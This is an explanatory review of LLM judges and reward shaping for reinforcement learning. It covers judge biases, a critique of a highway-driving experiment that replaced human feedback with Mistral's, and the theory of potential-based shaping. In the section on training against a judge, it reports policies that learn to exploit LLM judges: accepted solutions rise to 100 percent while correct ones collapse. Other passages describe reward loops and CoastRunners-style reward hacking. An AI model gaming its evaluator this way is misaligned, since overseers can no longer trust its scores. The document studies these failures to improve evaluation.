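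GPT-6.1 Sol was much worse at detecting when a robot lost progress than when it made progress. Given the frames of a video in order, the model detected 60 percent of advances but only 24 percent of setbacks. Given two frames at a time, it detected 36 percent of setbacks, but two thirds of the setbacks it reported weren't real. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 detected 24 and 33 percent of setbacks in the same two tests. General-purpose models detected a dropped object more often than an object put down in the wrong place, which looks like progress unless the model compares the placement with the instruction. None of the evaluators had a way to report that the camera didn't show enough to judge.

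Missed setbacks can create a positive cycle. Suppose a robot gets 1 point for every advance the model reports and loses 1 for every setback it reports. Picking up a cup and dropping it again should earn nothing, but with GPT-6.1 Sol's detection rates for frames in order, each repetition would earn about 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36 points on average, and more if the model sometimes mistook a setback for an advance. The usual test of such evaluators checks whether scores rise over time in successful runs, and Liang and colleagues point out that a clock would get a perfect score on it. Such a test wouldn't reveal this problem.

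### Biases in judging text

Researchers have studied LLM judges of text for longer, and they know several biases well. The usual test changes something that shouldn't matter and counts how many verdicts change. Some verdicts also change when a judge simply gets the same prompt again, so Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract those:

$$E = \text{share changed by the cue} - \text{share changed by repetition}$$

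If swapping two answers changes 10 verdicts in 100 and repeating the prompt changes 4, the bias is 6 points.

Swapping the order of the two answers changed at least 21 verdicts in 100 for two judges from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, but at most 6 in 100 for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) showed judges every pair in both orders and measured how far their rate of choosing the first answer was from 50 percent. The difference was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly the same verdicts when comparisons were repeated, so a very consistent judge can still be badly biased.

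Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict for any of 21 judges. But when Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers with filler, all five of the 2026 models too often rejected it, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding. The two studies' findings are compatible because extra length in an ordinary answer, unlike filler, may contain useful information. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones.

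**Self-preference** is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models (*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, 2026). Researchers test for it by having several models judge one another's answers. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may be better. *Judging the Judges* found that models didn't uniformly favour their own family, while *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges of images and text tended to score their own answers higher. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour any text they find easy to predict, which would include their own. Lukassen and colleagues didn't test self-preference, but they found that telling the 2026 models that a famous model had written an answer didn't bias them.

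Language models haven't become less sensitive to tone. Lukassen and colleagues used pairs in which both answers were correct but one was clearer. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the clearer answer 94 percent of the time, but only 77 percent after one of the answers had been padded or rewritten in an emotional tone. GPT-4o's share fell from 99 to 87 percent. The padding and rewriting may also have made some answers less clear, so part of each drop may be justified. The wording of the question matters too. In Motif, a slightly different prompt changed what the agent learned.

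The next table compares older and newer models on the weaknesses that several of these studies measured. Each figure is an error rate.

| Weakness | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when answers swap places (Lukassen and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o: 21% or more | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5: 6% or less |
| Picks the wrong answer when one is objectively correct (Norman and colleagues) | GPT-4o: 33% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 4% |
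| Picks the less clear answer after padding or a change of tone (Lukassen and colleagues) | GPT-4o: 13% | GPT-6.1 Sol: 23% |
| Misjudges whether a robot succeeded (Navasardyan and colleagues) | GPT-4o: 31% | Gemini 3 Flash: 23% |
| Misses a setback, given frames in order (Liang and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Terra: 87% | GPT-6.1 Sol: 76% |

The first two weaknesses have nearly disappeared in stronger models, but the other three remain. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, so the latest models may be better at judging whether a robot has succeeded.

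### Whether models inherit people's mistakes

Language models learn from human text and often from human preferences, so they could repeat people's errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having people and models judge the same pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer had more of a single feature: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

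The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of comparisons. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering answer 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Four smaller reward models, trained on a large collection of preference data, were close to people on flattery but disagreed with them on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness.

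Some of these errors may still have started with people. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers had lists, annotators chose it 65.5 percent of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4 percent. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a reward model can turn slight preferences like these into rules and apply them too widely. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove that the training data caused the errors.

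Other comparisons also find that language models and people share some biases but not others. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier work which found that language models mark down answers that express uncertainty, while people don't. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) cites a study of moral decisions in which a change of framing shifted 45 percent of models' responses and 5 percent of people's. It also cites evidence that both people and models are swayed by signs of authority and attractive formatting. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports conflicting results on whether models share the human preference for the status quo, with some models preferring it and others preferring change.

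A model can also agree with people about as often as they agree with each other and still tend to reject valid answers that it doesn't expect. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), people and LLM judges marked answers to riddles. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.79 to 0.81 between a judge and a person, and 0.80 between two people. But the LLM judges rejected 25 to 29 percent of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5 percent of answers that people had simply labelled correct. A judge may likewise reject an agent's behaviour when the agent finds an unexpected way to do its task. Unlike the human judges, the program that judged *Pac-Man* moves by a single winning strategy made this mistake.

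The judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two thirds of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Both results fit Shi and colleagues' finding that a second model helps less than people do. Models may share fewer errors when they judge robot videos. In *FailBench*, two models both misjudged, on average, only 28 percent of the attempts that at least one of them misjudged. Even so, a majority vote of the best three models scored only 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone.

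### When a policy trains against the judge

All of these tests use behaviour that nobody had optimised to score well with the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models on school mathematics problems, using an LLM judge's opinion of each solution as the only reward. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table gives results for the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters, on problems it hadn't trained on.

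| Judge | Solutions the judge accepted, before and after | Solutions that were correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Even the best of these judges, Qwen2.5 7B, became much less reliable. With its threshold set to accept 80 percent of correct solutions at the start, it accepted 16 percent of wrong solutions at first and 47 percent late in training. Many of the wrong solutions it accepted were fluent. For example, it accepted one from the larger trained model in which every step was right until the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

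Wang also trained both models with a reward for correct answers. The larger one improved by 5.4 points, so the judges were the reason it hadn't clearly improved when they supplied the reward. The smaller one didn't clearly improve with either kind of reward, but its accuracy collapsed only under the weaker judges. Larger judges from the same family were generally harder to fool. The largest had only 8 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't establish how hard a model like GPT-6.1 Sol would be to fool. A judge's ordinary accuracy may be a poor guide to this, since *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found that it did not predict which judges a trained policy would exploit.

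### How to compare people and models fairly

Agreement with human labels can't show whether a model judges better than people do, because a model that repeats people's errors also agrees with them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) calls this a limitation of every test that uses human annotations as its reference. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), if people had no real opinion about some items, a model's agreement with them on those items means nothing. When a model and people disagree, either may be wrong, as *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) points out.

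A fair comparison of people and language models as judges needs a reference that depends on neither. Robot assembly could supply one, because a force sensor can establish whether a peg is seated even when the video is ambiguous. Researchers would give people and a current model the same videos and instructions, then train one robot on the people's verdicts and another on the model's, with the same number of verdicts and the same amount of practice. The people and the model would then each judge both robots, and the sensor readings would show how many failures each judge had accepted as successes.

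If the model accepted far fewer failures as successes than people did from either robot, it could replace them on this task. If each judge mostly accepted failures from the robot trained on its own verdicts, combining their verdicts would work better, because each would catch the failures that the other had trained its robot to produce. If both accepted many failures from both robots, the researchers would need the sensor to decide whether a robot had succeeded.

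## What the highway-driving experiment showed about replacement

Nazir and Banerjee tested whether a language model can replace people in reward shaping, using control tasks instead of text, and concluded that it can. In a driving simulator, a car trained on a language model's feedback got the same score as one trained on an unbiased teacher's feedback, while feedback from biased teachers lowered the score by up to 94 percent.

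The experiment supports much less than that, mainly because no people took part and because the cars that tied had probably learned little more than to slow down.

### The task and the four kinds of feedback

The simulator, highway-v0, puts the agent's car on a four-lane road with 50 other vehicles. A run ends after 40 one-second steps or when the car crashes. The simulator's own reward favours speed and the right-hand lanes, and penalises crashes.

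All the methods start from a record of driving by an earlier policy. Feedback adjusts the reward at each step of the record, and a new policy learns from the adjusted rewards.

| Method | Source of feedback | How it changes the reward |
|---|---|---|
| HF-D | Simulated teacher | Score added directly |
| HF-RSM | Simulated teacher | A reward model learns the scores and supplies the addition |
| LLM-D | Mistral 7B | Score added directly |
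| LLM-HFBF | Simulated teacher, checked by Mistral 7B | Teacher's score added, or Mistral's if it finds bias |

The simulated teacher is a program with a list of 18 scores. At each step it adds together one score for lane changes, one for collision risk and one for speed in the current traffic. The "ideal" teacher gives +1 for keeping to a lane, +2 for a clear road ahead and +2 for going fast in light traffic, so a car that meets all three conditions gets +5.

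In LLM-D, the feedback comes from Mistral 7B, without further training. For each step, the prompt contains the car's state, action and lane, the simulator's reward, the next state, and whether the car crashed. Mistral rates the action's effectiveness as +2, 0 or −2, and the appropriateness of the simulator's reward as +1 or −1. The paper's text instead gives these adjustments as 0.5 and 0.2, without explaining the conversion. The difference matters because the simulator's reward lies between 0 and 1, so feedback of up to 3 can far outweigh it, while feedback of at most 0.7 only adjusts it.

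LLM-HFBF, the hybrid, shows Mistral the teacher's score as well and asks whether it is biased:

$$\hat r_t = \begin{cases} \hat r_t^{\text{teacher}} & \text{if Mistral finds no bias} \\ \hat r_t^{\text{Mistral}} & \text{if it does} \end{cases}$$

In the paper's example, the simulator gives a reward of 0.066 after a car crashes, and the teacher gives a score of +4. Mistral flags the score as biased and replaces it with −1.5, which changes the total reward for the step from 4.07 to −1.43. This discards the teacher's score entirely, whereas Horter and colleagues only gave suspicious labels less weight.

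To help Mistral judge, the prompt includes three summary numbers from principal component analysis, a method that compresses many correlated measurements into a few. Nazir and Banerjee describe these numbers as an objective picture of the driving, but the teacher's biased score is one of the measurements used to calculate them.

### Results in the first version and the revision

The first version of the paper tested an "aggressive" and a "conservative" teacher. The September 2025 revision replaced the conservative teacher with a "reckless adaptive" one and added a second task using a robot arm. The table gives the average reward per run on the highway.

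| Feedback | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal teacher, direct | 28.472 | 28.472 |
| Ideal teacher, through a reward model | 28.472 | 27.608 |
| Mistral, direct | 28.472 | 28.472 |
| Mistral correcting the aggressive teacher | 28.472 | 28.472 |
| Aggressive teacher, direct | 9.006 | 5.863 |
| Aggressive teacher, through a reward model | 24.269 | 29.431 |
| Conservative teacher, direct | 7.039 | not tested |
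| Conservative teacher, through a reward model | 24.269 | not tested |
| Reckless teacher, direct | not tested | 1.840 |
| Reckless teacher, through a reward model | not tested | 25.448 |

The fall of nearly 94 percent was from 28.472 to 1.840. In the first version, the largest fall was 75 percent. The figure grew because the revision used a new teacher, so it doesn't measure how much damage human bias does in general.

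### How biased the biased teachers were

The biases tested weren't minor, although both versions conclude that "even minor biases" in human feedback can do serious damage. In the first version, the conservative teacher gave the same score as the aggressive one in 14 of 18 cases and rewarded accelerating towards a possible collision, the opposite of what a cautious person would do. The two biased teachers were nearly the same, and through a reward model they produced identical results.

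In the revision, the reckless teacher's scores are also close to the aggressive one's, never differing by more than a point. Here is how the three teachers score the risk of collision.

| Situation | Ideal | Aggressive | Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road ahead | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Possible collision, car braking | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Possible collision, car accelerating | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| Collision less than half a second away | −2 | −1 | 0 |

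Both biased teachers score an imminent crash higher than an open road. Someone who enjoys fast driving would surely prefer the open road.

These scores may even have taught the car to crash on purpose. A car that keeps to its lane on a clear road, going fast in light traffic, gets −2 − 2 + 2 = −2 from the aggressive teacher at every step. The simulator adds at most 1, so the car loses at least 1 point per step. Ignoring discounting, it loses at least 40 points over 40 steps of good driving, but only a few if it crashes after three steps and ends the run. The Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, part of the simulator's documentation, forbids negative rewards because an agent may prefer to cause a collision and end the run early.

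The car could also earn positive reward by weaving through close traffic, which would probably end in a crash too. Either explanation fits the results, since cars with the aggressive teacher lasted 7 steps on average and those with the reckless teacher lasted 3. The experiment confirms that rewarding dangerous driving produces crashes, but it provides little evidence about what smaller, more ordinary biases would do.

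### Why so many methods tied

Four different methods got 28.472 in the first version, and three did in the revision. Such a tie would be very unlikely if the methods had taught the car different ways of driving. The simulator's reward formula suggests what happened instead. In the source code that the Farama Foundation publishes, the reward for one step on the road is

$$r = \frac{1 + 0.4\,v + 0.1\,\ell - c}{1.5}$$

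where v rises from 0 at 20 metres per second to 1 at 30, ℓ rises from 0 in the leftmost lane to 1 in the rightmost, and c is 1 if the car has crashed. A perfect run is worth 40. A car that never crashes and never earns any speed bonus gets between 26.7 and 29.3, depending on its lane.

The tied score of 28.472 falls within that range. Even if the car had spent every run in the leftmost lane, which earns no lane bonus, its speed bonus would correspond to a steady speed of only about 21.7 metres per second. The car starts each run at 25 metres per second, and its task is to drive fast.

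A simple policy of choosing "slower" at every step and never changing lanes would get exactly the tied score if the car's starting lanes average to the third from the left. Over 40 steps, the car earns 26.667 for staying on the road without crashing and 1.778 from the lane bonus. With the simulator's default speed control, it closes about 83 percent of the gap to its target speed each second, so it earns another 0.027 while slowing from 25 to 20. The total is 28.472.

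This doesn't prove that the tied cars drove this way, but another result suggests they did. Nazir and Banerjee also report a misalignment score that counts lane changes, collisions, low rewards and speed changes. It was 0.0 for every method that tied in the revision, which implies that none of those cars changed lanes. Policies that drive identically in the same test runs get identical scores, whoever supplied the feedback.

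The paper describes 28.472 as optimal or near-optimal performance, although it is 71 percent of the maximum and the aggressive teacher's reward model did better than that in the revision.

In the first of the two harder scenarios, slow vehicles fill the rightmost lane, where the simulator normally rewards driving. In the second, a slow vehicle blocks the middle lane. The ideal teacher and Mistral tied again, at 14.174 and 13.299. Their cars lasted only 20.2 and 19.6 of the 40 steps on average, so at least some runs ended in crashes. Mistral's feedback matched the ideal teacher's, but neither taught the car to handle these situations reliably.

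The tests were probably also very small. Every average run length reported is a multiple of 0.2, which is consistent with five runs per average. A car with a 20 percent chance of crashing on each run would still complete five runs safely 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). The results include no measure of spread.

### The missing comparison

None of the results come from a car trained on the simulator's reward alone. If such a car also scored 28.472, neither the ideal teacher nor Mistral would have contributed anything. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* makes this comparison in the same simulator, with 100 test runs per agent. The researchers took scores from two small language models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, and rescaled them to between 0 and 1. They then combined the score with the simulator's reward in three ways: adding the two, averaging them, or subtracting 0.5 from the score before adding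 it.

These are the results on the standard highway after 50,000 training steps. A speed score of 0 means an average of 20 metres per second or less, and 1 means 30 or more.

| Reward | Runs without a crash | Speed score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | 89% | 0.68 |
| Gemma, added | 95% | 0.23 |
| Gemma, averaged | 99% | 0.26 |
| Gemma, centred and added | 97% | 0.22 |
| Qwen, added | 91% | 0.32 |
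| Qwen, averaged | 57% | 0.78 |
| Qwen, centred and added | 80% | 0.70 |

Gemma's feedback made the car safer but much slower, although the prompt set a target of about 30 metres per second when safe. Qwen's feedback could make the car faster and far more likely to crash. So language models can also supply harmful rewards, even with no biased human involved. The effect depends on the model and on how its scores are used in the reward.

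The study also explains that crawling works so well in this simulator because faster vehicles pull away, leaving the slow car on an almost empty road with little to hit. The crash rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how well a car drives.

### A reward model that softened the bias

Nazir and Banerjee's results count against their worry that a reward model may amplify its teacher's bias. In the first version, the car trained by the aggressive teacher scored 9.006 when it received the teacher's scores directly and 24.269 when a reward model learned them first. In the revision, the reward model raised the car's score from 5.863 to 29.431, the highest of any method.

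They acknowledge that reward models can partly reduce bias, which they attribute to generalisation. A reward model trained on limited data may well smooth out extreme scores. It may also produce smaller rewards overall, so that the simulator's reward dominates and the car drives much as it would without a teacher. Comparing the average size of the learned rewards with that of the teacher's original scores would help distinguish these explanations.

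The finding weakens the argument that people's feedback is too biased to learn from, because in this experiment the usual way of learning from it removed most of the damage. It doesn't show that reward models are generally safe. Bharadwaj and colleagues' work on text suggests that they can exaggerate slight preferences.

### The robot arm

The methods do perform differently on the revision's second task, Reacher, in which an agent controls the two joints of a simulated arm and tries to bring its fingertip to a target. Rewards are negative, so scores closer to zero are better.

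| Feedback | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Mistral, direct | −11.6 |
| Mistral correcting the aggressive teacher | −12.2 |
| Reckless teacher, direct | −30.0 |
| Ideal teacher, direct | −38.2 |
| Aggressive teacher, direct | −80.3 |

Nazir and Banerjee write that Mistral matched the unbiased teacher in the highway-driving experiment, but it did far better than that teacher. This is the paper's best evidence for Mistral. The hybrid's result is also impressive because it started from the worst teacher's scores.

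However, the reckless teacher also beat the ideal one. The paper lists this improvement of about 21 percent as a degradation. The "ideal" rules must suit the task badly if reckless feedback works better, so beating them is not much of an achievement. It is hard to tell what went wrong because the paper says only that the arm's rules are conceptually similar to those for driving. The experiment again included no agent trained without feedback.

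The hybrid may have succeeded on both tasks simply because Mistral flagged nearly every score from the aggressive teacher. That would make the hybrid almost the same method as LLM-D, so the two would perform alike. The paper doesn't report how often Mistral flagged a score or how often it was right. The researchers also tested the hybrid only with the aggressive teacher, so they didn't check whether Mistral would leave good feedback alone.

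### What Mistral made of the driving records

Nazir and Banerjee present both tasks as continuous control in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots, but only the arm task fits that description. The Farama Foundation's *Reacher* lists it among the MuJoCo tasks, and the action for each joint can be any value between −1 and 1. Highway-v0 belongs to a separate package, and the Farama Foundation's *Environments* gives its action type as discrete. The car receives one of five commands at each step.

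Mistral seems to have misinterpreted these commands. In the first version's sample output, it treats action 0 as the car doing nothing. According to the Farama Foundation's *Actions*, 0 means moving one lane to the left and 1 means doing nothing. Mistral's interpretation would be right only if the car was already in the leftmost lane, where the simulator ignores the command. The prompt didn't explain the numbers, so adding an explanation could fix this.

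The revision's sample contains another misreading. A car has crashed and received a reward of 0.075, and Mistral's response states that the reward should have been negative. But the simulator's scale runs from 0 to 1, so 0.075 is close to the lowest possible reward. Mistral still correctly penalised the crash, but the prompt included the crash flag, so a one-line program that subtracts points whenever the flag is 1 would have done the same. Testing such a program as a fifth method would have shown whether a language model's knowledge of driving benefited the car.

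### What simulated teachers can show about people

Nazir and Banerjee call their work a proof of concept and give sensible reasons for using rules. Rules are transparent, consistent and easy to control, and other researchers use them when human feedback is scarce or expensive. A simulated teacher also lets researchers change one bias while holding everything else fixed, which is almost impossible with a person. This makes it useful for testing how an algorithm responds to a known error.

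The experiment can't show how often people make that error. Nazir and Banerjee took the idea for their biased profiles from research on risky and erratic driving, but that research describes how people drive, and a reckless driver might still give sensible feedback to a robot. The profiles also leave out habits found in experiments with real trainers, such as reacting late or praising an action before it happens.

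Rules are convenient because they are consistent, but that consistency is a problem in this experiment. Nazir and Banerjee criticize human feedback for being inconsistent, yet their simulated teachers are biased in the same way every time. The experiment therefore compares a language model with teachers that lack the main fault the model was supposed to avoid.

Nazir and Banerjee list mostly practical limits. Mistral can process only short records at a time, its feedback needs costly hardware, and the prompts take careful work, which may need repeating for each new task. They also want to test other language models and more complex environments. They don't list a trial with human teachers, although it would do the most to answer the question in their title.

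### A comparison that would answer the question

Several recent studies come close to testing people against language models on control tasks. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses GPT-4o to reward and correct agents that play *Pong* or control simulated walking robots. Its human baseline is a reward function that people designed in advance, so nobody gave feedback while watching the agents. *PCGRLLM* (2025) also compares reward functions designed by people with those designed by a model, for a system that generates game levels. The human-designed functions worked better on tasks with several conditions, while the model's worked better on spatial problems.

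Other studies use real people but give them a different job from the model's. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) uses human feedback to improve reward functions that a language model writes, much as Yu and colleagues did with their volunteers. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a vision-language model compares clips in place of human annotators. None of these studies compares agents trained with human feedback to agents trained with a model's feedback of the same kind on the same behaviour.

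A direct comparison could use the same highway with a few changes, starting with a better measure of success, such as the distance covered in 40 seconds, counted as zero if the car crashes. This would distinguish a car that drives slowly at 20 metres per second, covering 800 metres, from one that drives safely at 30, covering 1,200. The researchers would choose the measure beforehand and keep it out of training.

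People and a current language model would then read the same instructions and watch the same clips. Both should compare pairs of clips instead of giving scores, partly because people use rating scales differently. Comparisons may suit models better too. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) cites an earlier system, RL-VLM-F, in which rewards learned from a model's comparisons outperformed the model's raw scores on every task tested. Each teacher would make the same number of comparisons, and the researchers would rescale the learned rewards to the same average size, so that no teacher could do better just because its rewards influenced the car less.

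At least 30 or 40 people should each train a separate car, so that the results apply to people in general and not just to one good or bad teacher. The experiment should also include several language models for the same reason, since Qwen and Gemma behaved so differently. The researchers would need roughly 320 test runs of each car to distinguish one that avoids crashing 89 percent of the time from one that does so 95 percent of the time.

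Training three more cars would make the results much easier to interpret. One would learn from the simulator's reward alone, another from the one-line program that penalises crashes, and the third from a language model's comparisons, shuffled so that each was matched to the wrong pair of clips. If the third car drove as well as the one trained on the unshuffled comparisons, the model's judgement would have contributed nothing.

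If the cars taught by a language model then covered more distance than most of the cars taught by people, and clearly more than these three, that would be good evidence for replacing people on this task. If the cars taught by people did worse, the researchers should also retrain them with an algorithm that treats feedback as a comment on the car's current policy, since the problem might be how the first algorithm used the feedback.

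The first steps need no volunteers. Nazir and Banerjee have published their code, so anyone could test a car with no feedback, one with shuffled feedback and one that always chooses "slower". If all three scored 28.472, the tie would not show whether a language model can replace a teacher.

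## Whether the form of the shaping reward can contain errors

People and language models both make mistakes that nobody knows how to correct completely. A designer can limit the damage by adding human or model judgements to the task reward in a form that can't change which behaviour is best. Potential-based shaping is one such form, and it guarantees this however bad the judgements are. But the guarantee covers less than it seems to, and it doesn't apply to the best-known attempt to use potential-based shaping with language models.

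### Scoring states instead of steps

Potential-based shaping starts with a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a score. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding F to a task reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the task, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal.

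The corridor robot, three tiles from its door, shows how this works. A bonus of 3 points for every step forward made it shuffle in front of the door for ever. Suppose instead that its three tiles have scores of 0, 3 and 6, rising towards the door, and that the door itself has a score of 0 because the run ends there. With γ = 0.9, the first step adds 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7, the second adds 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4, and the last adds 0 − 6 = −6 to the 10 points for arriving. The straight walk returns

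$$2.7 + 0.9 \times 2.4 + 0.81 \times (10 - 6) = 8.1$$

which is what it returned without any shaping. A step back from the last tile now adds 0.9 × 3 − 6 = −3.3, and a robot that shuffles for ever gets a total of exactly 0.

The proof takes only a few lines, which Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets out. Under the best policy, the value of an action is the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action after it:

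$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then add γΦ(s′) next to the reward and subtract it again inside the maximum, which changes nothing overall:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} \big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\right]$$

The reward on the right is now R + F, the shaped reward. So Q* − Φ satisfies the equation that defines the best action values in the shaped task, and only one function can satisfy it. Therefore

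$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. On the tile next to the door, stepping forward is worth 10 and stepping back is worth 8.1, and with the potential they are worth 4 and 2.1. Action values under any fixed policy shift in the same way, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal and the advantage of each action doesn't change.

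Positive cycles disappear for a related reason. Without discounting, a loop through states A, B and C adds

$$\big(\Phi(B)-\Phi(A)\big) + \big(\Phi(C)-\Phi(B)\big) + \big(\Phi(A)-\Phi(C)\big) = 0$$

because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Klassen's example is a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gets 100 at the goal. If steps towards the goal earn a bonus of 3, then a step forward and a step back return 2 − 1 = 1, and the bicycle can do better by circling for ever than by finishing. If the states have scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9 instead, the step back costs 4 and the pair returns −2, the same as in the original task.

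With discounting, a lap of n steps from state s adds (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), which usually isn't zero. But as Bahrpeyma explains, the added reward over a whole run still totals −Φ of the starting state, whatever the agent does. No policy can raise its return by looping, so this form of reward would not have created the loop that the dog trainers' praise did.

This depends on giving a score of zero to every state that ends a run. Suppose the corridor robot could also step back into a broom cupboard, which ends the run and earns nothing, and the designer mistakenly gives the cupboard a score of 12. Stepping into it would return 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, more than the 8.1 for making the delivery.

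### A wrong task reward stays wrong

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves whatever behavior the task reward makes optimal, including reward hacking. The CoastRunners boat had the game's score as its task reward, so even a perfect potential for racing would have left staying in the lagoon just as rewarding in the long run. Potential-based shaping therefore keeps errors in the shaping reward from changing which behavior is optimal, but it does not correct errors in the task reward.

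The theorem also doesn't address how long learning takes. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping that uses the potential as its first guess at the action values. A bad potential is therefore like a bad first guess, which experience can eventually correct. Bahrpeyma cautions that the result applies to agents that store a separate value for every state and action, and doesn't automatically carry over to neural networks. In experiments with neural networks, adding a constant to every score changed how well shaping worked, although in theory this makes no difference.

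The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, since the agent would then have almost nothing left to learn, but designers can only estimate that value. In one grid world that Klassen describes, the agent loses 1 point per step and a move succeeds 80 percent of the time, so a state ten tiles from the goal gets a potential of −10/0.8 = −12.5.

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko tested how much a bad potential hurts learning. They trained a simulated robot arm to open a door, with a task reward for having the door open. The potential came from comparisons between images, and a program made a chosen share of these comparisons wrong. When most were wrong, the potential steered the arm away from the goal, and early in training the arm did worse than one without shaping. It still learned the task, even when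 every comparison was wrong, and averaged over 20 runs it ended up ahead of the arm without shaping.

The researchers suggest that even misdirected shaping made the arm explore more. That may not happen elsewhere, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it. In a larger task, a bad potential may keep the agent away from the goal until its training budget runs out.

### When the potential changes during training

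A potential learned from feedback usually changes as new feedback arrives. Suppose a robot enters a room when the room's potential is 5, and an update then lowers it to 2. Ignoring discounting, the robot got 5 points for entering but loses only 2 for leaving, so it gains 3 points by returning to where it started.

A theorem that Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012, which Bahrpeyma sets out in detail, avoids this by using the same version of a score for arriving in a state and for leaving it:

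$$F_k = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$$

Here k is the step number, and Φₖ is the potential at step k. The scores cancel as before, and the optimal policies don't change.

Many modern agents break this pairing because they store past steps and learn from them again later. The designer must then choose which version of the potential to use for a stored step. Bahrpeyma examines this case and several others.

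| How the potential changes | What the theory guarantees |
|---|---|
| On a timetable, with matching scores | The task's optimal policies |
| With the agent's own estimates or stored experience | At most a result about a larger problem that includes the agent's internal state |
| Stored steps keep the old score for leaving but get a new one for arriving | Nothing |
| Stored steps get both scores from the newest potential | The optimal policies under each version, but not that learning settles as versions change |
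| A changing weight multiplies the finished shaping reward | Nothing |

The mistake in the last row is easy to make because fading out a doubtful source of reward seems cautious. If a step forward adds 3 points and the weight halves before a step back that would have subtracted 3, the robot keeps 1.5 points. The weight has to multiply the potential before the subtraction, so that the reward is γwₖ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₖΦ(s).

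In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any advice into a changing potential and claimed that it preserved the optimal policies. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the method could change them, and that correcting it removed much of its benefit. In their own method, the advice influences which action the agent picks but leaves the reward unchanged. This influence fades to zero, so under the method's conditions the agent reaches an optimal policy even if the advice is misleading.

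### Turning a language model's rankings into reward

Lin, Shi and colleagues applied the idea of score differences to error-prone language models in *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (2024). Their aim was for the agent to get almost no reward where the language model is unsure, instead of a misleading one. The method has four steps:

1. Sample pairs of consecutive states from the environment, such as an agent standing beside a key and then holding it.
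2. Describe both states to the language model in words and ask whether the change is good for the task. Ask the same question several times.
3. Train a score model σ on the answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
4. Reward the agent for each step with the difference between the two scores:

$$r_t = \sigma(s_t) - \sigma(s_{t-1})$$

Repeated questions matter because the score model learns from the share of answers on each side. If a share c of the answers favour the second state, and no other pair interferes, the best-fitting difference between the scores is

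$$\sigma(s_t) - \sigma(s_{t-1}) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

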